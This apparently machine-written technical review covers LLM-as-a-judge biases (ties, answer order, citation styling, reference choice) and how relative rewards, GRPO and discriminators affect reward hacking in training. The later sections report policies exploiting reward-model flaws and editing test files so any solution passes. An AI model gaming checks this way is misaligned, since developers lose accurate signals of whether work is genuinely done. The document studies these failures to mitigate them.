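Developers can also make scores less coarse by taking an average of the possible scores, weighted by probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, but most users record only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both get a 7, though their averages are 7.4 and 6.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench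 from 84.0% to 88.0%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. GPT-4o reached 90.5% when it compared answers, but Llama got no higher than 76.8% when it saw both answers, so comparison may require a more capable judge.

These accuracies are for judges that gave a score immediately. When the judges wrote their reasoning first, the probabilities became more concentrated on one score and the averages were often less accurate. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, a developer can average repeated scores instead. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so averaging must have broken many of the ties in favor of the wrong response.

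### The cost of always choosing a winner

A judge that rarely declares a tie will also choose winners when it has little reason to. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports unstable winners in a test with 29 questions, in which the prompt allowed ties. For each question, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared the same two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The two answers' average scores typically differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question, and on about a quarter of the questions more than 20% did.

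The paper treats this as evidence that comparison amplifies differences that don't exist, which is true of some questions but probably not most. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, so two averages of 50 scores would differ by about 0.1 points by chance. Gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 are larger, which suggests the judges did detect small differences. Their verdicts were also fairly consistent on most questions, with a median of only 4% to 6% going against the majority. The paper found no significant gap in scores across all questions, but that test would miss differences that favoured one chatbot on some questions and the other on the rest.

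For the unstable questions, one comparison isn't enough. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs about 87% of the time, and it took a majority of 11 runs to reach 95%. On the hardest questions, even 50 runs did not produce a stable winner. Minimizing the randomness of the output cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but one question still had an even split. The paper attributes the remaining variation to small differences in how the provider's computers run the model. However, the order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would produce an even split too.

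Encouraging ties can create the opposite problem. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared plain answers with near-copies that added source labels and other signs of evidence but no new content, so the right verdict was a tie. On questions that combine facts from several articles, GPT-5.5 chose the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations reduced this preference and eventually removed it.

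The same instructions also made the judges overlook real differences. Zhao and colleagues made 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the evidence. Both human annotators preferred the answer without citations in 91 of them. With a fairly strict instruction, Claude preferred it in 71.5% of verdicts and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and they declared ties in the rest. With the strictest instruction, which told the judge to declare a tie unless the answers clearly differed in substance, those figures fell to between 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5 preferred the answer without citations only 2% of the time. Accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was plainly wrong, so a developer who tested the judges only on pairs with an obvious error would not have noticed the loss.

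A tie can therefore mean that two answers are equal, that they are too close for people to separate, or that the judge no longer detects differences. Developers need test pairs of all three kinds to know which ties they are getting. Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the citation style before the comparison. One model call rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, evidence and reasoning, and a second call compares the records. The three judges then preferred the better answer in at least 97% of verdicts, at more than five times the price. The record also lists missing evidence, so the first call may already do part of the judging.

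### Which answer comes first?

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether judges can tell the design of a machine-learning study from a copy with a planted flaw. Judges often chose the sound design when it was in one position but not when it was in the other. Their correct choices were rarely lucky guesses. When a judge was right in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92.0% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The order therefore affected whether these judges noticed a flaw they were able to find.

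Estimates of the order effect vary widely, partly because researchers measure it differently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. Among 21 judges, the figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Other studies count how often the winner changes when the answers swap places. A judge can score zero on the first measure and still change its verdict often if it favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in an equal number of others.

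In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four older families of open models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts after a swap. A judge that chose at random would reverse half its verdicts, so a higher rate means that position had a systematic effect. The problem also appears in stronger models when the texts are long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports reversal rates of up to 78.7% for GPT-4o mini and 55.6% for GPT-5.2. The low rates that Lukassen and colleagues found for the newest judges may therefore not hold for longer documents.

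The standard remedy is to average the results over both orders, as in the Ukrainian grammar test. For the typed decision models, this doubled the number of judgments and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. When the verdicts from the two orders completely contradict each other, the average is 50%, and the result is better described as a tie.

Absolute scoring also has an order effect. The instructions usually include a rubric that lists the possible scores and what each one means, so the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges favoured options in particular positions on that list. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shifted when the researchers relabelled the options or changed the reference answer given with the rubric. Shuffling the options and averaging the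 scores should reduce the position effect in the same way as swapping the order of two answers in a comparison.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose a judge compares three answers in pairs, and from each pair prefers the answer that wins on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
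| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and clarity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle with no best answer. A single set of scores can't produce a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. The Bradley–Terry model has the same property, so it has to treat at least one of the verdicts as noise.

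With UltraFeedback answers, Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. A judge that chose every winner at random would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or a quarter of the time, so some of the contradictions could come from random choices between close answers rather than from changing criteria. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that even GPT-4 produced many cycles. Rewording the instructions doesn't seem to help much, since the paper also reports that earlier researchers who tried six different prompts made only limited progress.

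When a judge ranks three answers together, the third can also change the order of the other two. Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama judges rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D. The smaller judge reversed its order of A and B in 10.5% of cases, and the larger one in 7.1%. The rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when the replaced answer was at the start of the list instead of the end.

### Choosing the reference answer

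The number of model pairs grows quickly as models are added, so many leaderboards compare each model's answers only with those of one reference model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied cycles in the judge's preferences in this setting, where they are a particular problem because they can make the ranking depend on which model is the reference.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of reference model matters. They had five judges compare all 231 pairings of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark, more than 850,000 comparisons in total. They then tried each model as the only reference and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all the comparisons. The table shows three of the references, with DeepSeek-V3 as the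 judge. The last column gives the rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference model | Strength among the 22 | Pairs in the wrong order | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Middling | 5 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | 20 | 0.45 |
| o3 | Strongest | 21 | 0.32 |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst reference because it won too often. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Two models that both lose to o3 on a prompt get the same result, even if one answer is much better than the other. A reference that nearly always loses has the same problem. Comparison with a reference is in effect a very coarse score (win, tie or loss), and it hides differences just as the ties in Landesberg's experiment did.

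Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their answers get different verdicts against the reference. With o3 as the reference, this was true 45% of the time on average. The best reference, o3-mini, reached 61%. Suppose one model really is better and comes out ahead on 55% of the informative prompts. Detecting this reliably takes about 617 informative prompts, so the benchmark would need

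617 / 0.61 ≈ 1,012 prompts with o3-mini

617 / 0.45 ≈ 1,371 prompts with o3

Arena-Hard has only 750, which is too few to separate closely matched models with either reference.

The choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. When the researchers used all the comparisons, the correlation with people's votes differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judge. For a given judge, it varied by 0.18 to 0.31 depending on the reference. But even with all the comparisons, DeepSeek-V3's ranking had a correlation of only 0.50 with people's votes, so a better reference can't fix a judge that disagrees with people.

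Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding a single reference where possible. With two or three models, comparing them all directly takes no more comparisons than comparing each with an outside reference. Researchers who have improved an existing method can use that method as the reference, because it is the comparison they care about. For ranking more models, they suggest choosing a reference from the middle of the group and testing it on about ten prompts to check that it doesn't win or lose nearly every time. That reference will become weak relative to the group as better models join, so people who run leaderboards have to replace it from time to time.

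The table below lists the main ways a judge can go wrong under each method and the best-supported remedies.

| Exploit or error | When the judge scores | When the judge compares | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, flattering or academic style | Changed about 9% of preferences in 2024 models | Changed about 35% | Score separately if the real differences are large; test with the style on each answer in turn |
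| Deliberately optimised text | Less resistant | More resistant | Compare with a genuine answer |
| Signs of evidence, such as source labels | Little tested | GPT-5.5 chose them in 86% of near-copies | Remove the styling but keep the evidence, then compare |
| Small but real differences | Often lost in ties | Usually found by a capable judge | Average the score probabilities, or compare |
| No real difference | Usually a tie | Often an unstable winner | Repeat the comparison and accept ties |
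| Instructions to ignore presentation | Little tested | Can turn real differences into ties | Test on equal and unequal pairs |
| Order | Depends on the order of options in the rubric | Depends on the order of the answers | Average over different orders |
| Contradictory verdicts | A single set of scores has no cycles | 8% to 11% of cases for two Llama 3 judges | Compare all pairs and report the cycles |
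| Unsuitable reference answer | Can shift the score if the rubric includes one | Hides differences if it nearly always wins or loses | Choose a middling reference and test it on a few prompts |

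## Does rewarding relative success prevent reward hacking?

Developers can also use a reference answer in training, by rewarding the policy for beating it rather than for getting a high score. In the simplest version, the developer subtracts the reference's score from the policy's score. This doesn't change which policy is best, so the best policy exploits any flaws in the reward model as much as it would without the reference.

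### What subtraction leaves unchanged

Take one prompt, and let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy writes answer *y*. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) · *r*(*y*) − β · *D*(π, π_ref)

As in DPO, this is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. Now subtract a reference score *b*, which can differ between prompts but can't depend on *y*:

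Σ π(*y*) · [*r*(*y*) − *b*] − β · *D*(π, π_ref) = *J*(π) − *b* · Σ π(*y*) = *J*(π) − *b*

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If an honest answer scores 2, an answer that exploits a flaw scores 7 and the reference scores 3, the rewards become −1 and 4, and the exploit is still 5 points ahead. The result also holds if the developer samples the reference at random, as long as the sampling doesn't depend on the policy's answer. The Bradley–Terry loss is unaffected by such shifts for a similar reason. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a related 1999 result by Ng and colleagues about bonuses that speed up learning without changing the best policy.

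If a relative reward does reduce hacking, the cause must be something other than the subtraction. The reward may level off, some prompts may count for more than others, training may be less noisy, or the reference may change along with the policy.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested a method close to pure subtraction. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to five answers to each prompt. They then trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the reward for each new answer was its score minus the average score of the earlier answers to the same prompt. On about 100 prompts that tested harmlessness, evaluators preferred the new policy's answer in 32.4% of cases and ordinary PPO's in 14.7%, with ties in the rest.

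Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction gives less influence to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. They show that when the reward is 1 or 0, and the reward model wrongly rewards bad answers with probability *c*₀ and wrongly rejects good ones with probability *c*₁, the average contrastive reward is proportional to 1 − *c*₀ − *c*₁, so it shrinks as errors become more likely. But the ordinary reward already has this property, because a good answer receives 1 − *c*₁ on average and a bad one receives *c*₀, a gap of 1 − *c*₀ − *c*₁.

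Less noise is a better explanation. Training estimates how to change the policy from a limited sample of answers. If most answers to an easy prompt score 10, training on a mediocre answer that scores 9 still strongly raises that answer's probability, and only further sampling corrects this. Subtracting 10 from the score makes training slightly lower the probability instead. A reference based on one random answer is also noisy, which fits the results. On general dialogue, a separate reward model preferred the new policy to ordinary PPO 49.2% of the time with one reference answer per prompt and 54.4% with five.

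Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor that restored the original reward's average size. This scaling can change which policy is best. If the average had dropped from 6 to 2, the factor would be 3, which has the same effect as cutting the penalty weight β to a third. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker penalty.

### A reward that levels off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the difference through a curve that flattens out:

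reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r* − *r*_ref))

The reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference, so the method is called Preference as Reward (PAR). Moving from level with the reference to 1 point ahead raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while moving from 5 points ahead to 6 raises it by only 0.004.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts and compared several ways of transforming the reward. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained policy to the starting model, after a correction for length.

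| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus its running average, divided by its running spread | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to a band around its running average | 0% |
| Logarithm of the chance of beating a strong reference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Subtracting an average did nothing to prevent the collapse, as the proof would suggest. The rescaled score, which uses no reference answer, did nearly as well as PAR, so limiting the reward seems to matter more than making it relative. Clipping also limits the reward, but its limits rise with the running average, which may be why it failed. The reference answer still helps because it puts the steep part of the curve where the policy starts. The same curve did much worse without it. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

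A reward that levels off removes the incentive to seek very high scores, which were the least reliable. The reward model's preferences tracked the judge's verdicts until the predicted chance of winning passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also supports a limit by proving that the best transformed reward has a threshold.

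PAR still rewards a higher-scoring exploit more than an honest answer. Suppose an honest answer leads the reference by 2 points and an exploit leads it by 7. PAR reduces the gap between their rewards from 5 to 0.118. Under the best policy, a gap of *g* multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(*g*/β). With β = 0.1, PAR's gap multiplies them by only 3.3, but with the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the factor is about 19 billion. A policy trained for long enough could therefore still learn the exploit. In practice, PAR's win rate stayed high through a second pass over the data, while the rescaled score's win rate fell. Fu and colleagues describe the main benefit as a longer period in which to stop training safely.

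Some of that benefit comes from steadier training. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make the critic hard to train. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic, and PAR helped less with it. With GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward ended slightly higher, at 84% compared with 81% for PAR.

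### Choosing an answer to beat

PAR still scores each answer separately. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a judge that compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference. The reward is the judge's estimated probability that the policy's answer is better, averaged over both orders of presentation. A 70-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.3 on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. Results on public tests were mixed, with a gain from 52.1 to 55.1 on a set of difficult science questions and a drop from 47.4 to 45.9 on a coding test.

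Xu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to less reward hacking, but they don't measure hacking directly. The judge was more accurate than the separate scorer on two of three test sets, which could explain some of the gain.

A levelling reward also changes how much each prompt counts. If the policy's chance of winning is *p*, the slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even match and less than 0.05 when the policy wins 95% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the policy and the reference are close, so the choice of reference matters. Xu and colleagues had the starting model write several answers to each prompt and used the one that a reward model scored highest as the reference. The trained policy's overall score rose from 39.2 with a single random answer as the reference to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50.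 They suggest that with so many candidates, the reward model starts to pick answers it scores too highly. Using the worst of five gave 40.1, still better than a random answer, perhaps because the worst answer's quality varied less between prompts.

A reference can also be too strong to be useful. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on a system for writing research reports, first tried scoring each report separately, but about half the scores were close to the maximum. It then based the reward on whether each report won, tied or lost against a stronger model's report. The model being trained lost nearly every time, which left it almost nothing to learn from, and the reward had to be redesigned. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same problem when o3 was the reference on a leaderboard.

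Updating the reference as the policy improves would keep the match close, but it would also remove the limit on the reward. Suppose an exploit adds 1 point to the policy's score in each round of training. Against a fixed reference, the reward rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so each extra point adds less. If the reference is always the policy's previous answer, the reward is 0.73 in every round, and the incentive to add another point does not shrink.

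### Eight answers to one prompt

GRPO takes the moving reference further by comparing the policy's answers with each other. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt. To calculate each answer's training signal, called its advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose seven of eight answers score 2, and the eighth exploits a flaw and scores 7. The average is 2.625 and the standard deviation is 1.654, so the exploit's advantage is

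(7 − 2.625) / 1.654 ≈ 2.65

If the exploit leads by *L* points instead of 5, it is 7*L*/8 above the average and the standard deviation is √7 · *L*/8. Dividing the first by the second gives √7, or about 2.65, for any *L*, so an exploit that leads by a hundredth of a point is reinforced as strongly as one that leads by 5.

The advantages change as the exploit spreads:

| Answers that exploit the flaw | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest answer |
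|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training discourages an honest answer most strongly when the other seven exploit the flaw. Once all eight exploit it equally, each gets a relative score of zero, and nothing in the reward discourages the exploit. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model, if the developer uses one, still pulls the policy back. Comparing answers within a group can't reveal a flaw they all share, though raw scores wouldn't discourage the exploit either.

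*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of test answers, up from 69.5%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are also common in ordinary training. In *PAPO* (2026), which used right-or-wrong rewards, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%.

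The top row of the table also shows that one exploit pushes all seven honest answers below average, even though those answers haven't changed. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) addresses this problem by assessing each answer in two ways and reducing the influence of rewards that appear unreliable.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also help, because it shrinks large leads as well as enlarging small ones. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models with a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They compared GRPO with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight answers with one refusal, RLOO would give the refusal an advantage of 6 and GRPO would give it 2.65. GRPO reduced reward hacking but didn't prevent it, with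 48% to 53% of answers hacked, compared with 67% to 68% under RLOO.

### Win rates as rewards

In *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an image generator makes eight images for each prompt, a judge compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The researchers wanted to stop GRPO from magnifying tiny differences between scores. With ordinary scores, one reward model had pushed the generator towards unnaturally dark images and another towards severely oversaturated ones.

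Win rates don't stop GRPO from magnifying small score differences, because it divides by the standard deviation whether it uses scores or win rates. Eight evenly spaced scores from 2.00 to 2.07 give the top image an advantage of 1.53, and so do the corresponding win rates. Win rates do limit the advantage of an outlier. If the seven honest scores run from 1.7 to 2.3 in steps of 0.1 and an exploit scores 7, the exploit's advantage is 2.63 with scores and 1.53 with win rates. If the seven honest answers tie, win rates no longer help, and the exploit's advantage is 2.65 either way.

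As a control, Wang and colleagues converted one reward model's scores into win rates without changing the model. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images but raised the score on their benchmark only from 63.6 to 64.3. Switching to a judge that compares images directly raised it to 69.5, so most of the measured gain in quality came from the new judge.

Later results also favour direct comparison, though few of them measure hacking. *MatrixReward* (2026) averaged 63.0 across four writing and research benchmarks when it used comparisons and 57.9 when it used separate scores.

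*ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating driving videos, found that scoring outputs separately sometimes led to reward hacking, while comparing them gave vehicles more realistic shapes and lighting. But comparison doesn't remove the need for other safeguards. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewards the winner of each pair and still has to penalise length separately, by giving the shortest winning answers the largest reward.

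Win rates also don't show whether the group as a whole is improving. Every comparison has one winner, so the average win rate is always one half, whether all eight answers are excellent or all eight exploit the same flaw. A developer who watches the average reward during training will see a flat line in either case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a zero-sum tournament, in which one answer's win rate can rise only if another's falls.

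Paying answers to differ from one another might keep some honest ones in the group, but GRPO weakens that incentive. An answer that differs from the rest also makes the rest more different from it, which raises their rewards and therefore the average that GRPO subtracts. For a bonus based on pairs, Gao and colleagues prove that the share of its intended weight that survives in a group of *K* answers is

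(*K* − 2) / (2(*K* − 1))

This is 3/7 for eight answers and zero for two. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward corrects the problem. In a test where a model had to reproduce the spread of human opinion with two samples per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while the corrected method lowered it to 0.08.

### Comparing with demonstrations

To detect a flaw that all the policy's answers share, the comparison has to include answers from somewhere else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the policy's outputs from a set of demonstrations. The reward is

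reward = (1 if the output passes the checker, otherwise 0) × *D*

where *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the output is a demonstration. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes.

The experiment used arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both a solution and the file that tests it. The model can solve the puzzle or edit the test so that any solution passes. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, and 10% of them contained the edited test.

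For a discriminator that sees equal numbers of demonstrations and outputs, the best possible *D* for a feature is its share among the demonstrations divided by the sum of its shares in both groups. If the edited test is the only feature that matters, this gives:

| Policy's passing outputs with an edited test | *D* with an edited test | *D* with an intact test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
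| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The discriminator penalises cheating only once it is more common in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations. This fits the training results, where cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. The rate of genuinely solved puzzles rose from 20% to 60%. Policies trained with the checker alone ended with cheating rates above 96%, even when the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The 1% rate with the discriminator is lower than the 10% in the demonstrations, so the simple calculation doesn't fully explain the drop.

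Damani and colleagues also use GRPO, so if all eight outputs in a group cheat in the same way, each gets the same low reward and an advantage of zero, and the discriminator can't correct the policy. If one output passes with the test intact, the discriminator gives it a much higher reward than the other seven, whereas the checker alone would reward all eight equally. An honest attempt that fails still gets no reward, so the policy has to solve some puzzles honestly before the discriminator can help.

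A second experiment suggests why one reference answer may not be enough. The policy was rewarded when an LLM judge preferred its story to a human story on the same prompt. With that reward alone, more than half of the policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. An ominous tone isn't a flaw in a single story, so a judge that reads two stories at a time has no reason to penalize it. A discriminator can learn that ominous stories usually come from the policy. Adding a discriminator to the reward kept the range of tones closer to the human range, though the win rate was slightly lower.

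Irrelevant differences can mislead the discriminator, as distractor features mislead LLM judges. When it was given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues avoided this by giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead. The method also depends on the demonstrations. If most of them contain a flaw, the discriminator won't penalise it. The discriminator may also penalise a solution that is better than any of the demonstrations because it looks unfamiliar.
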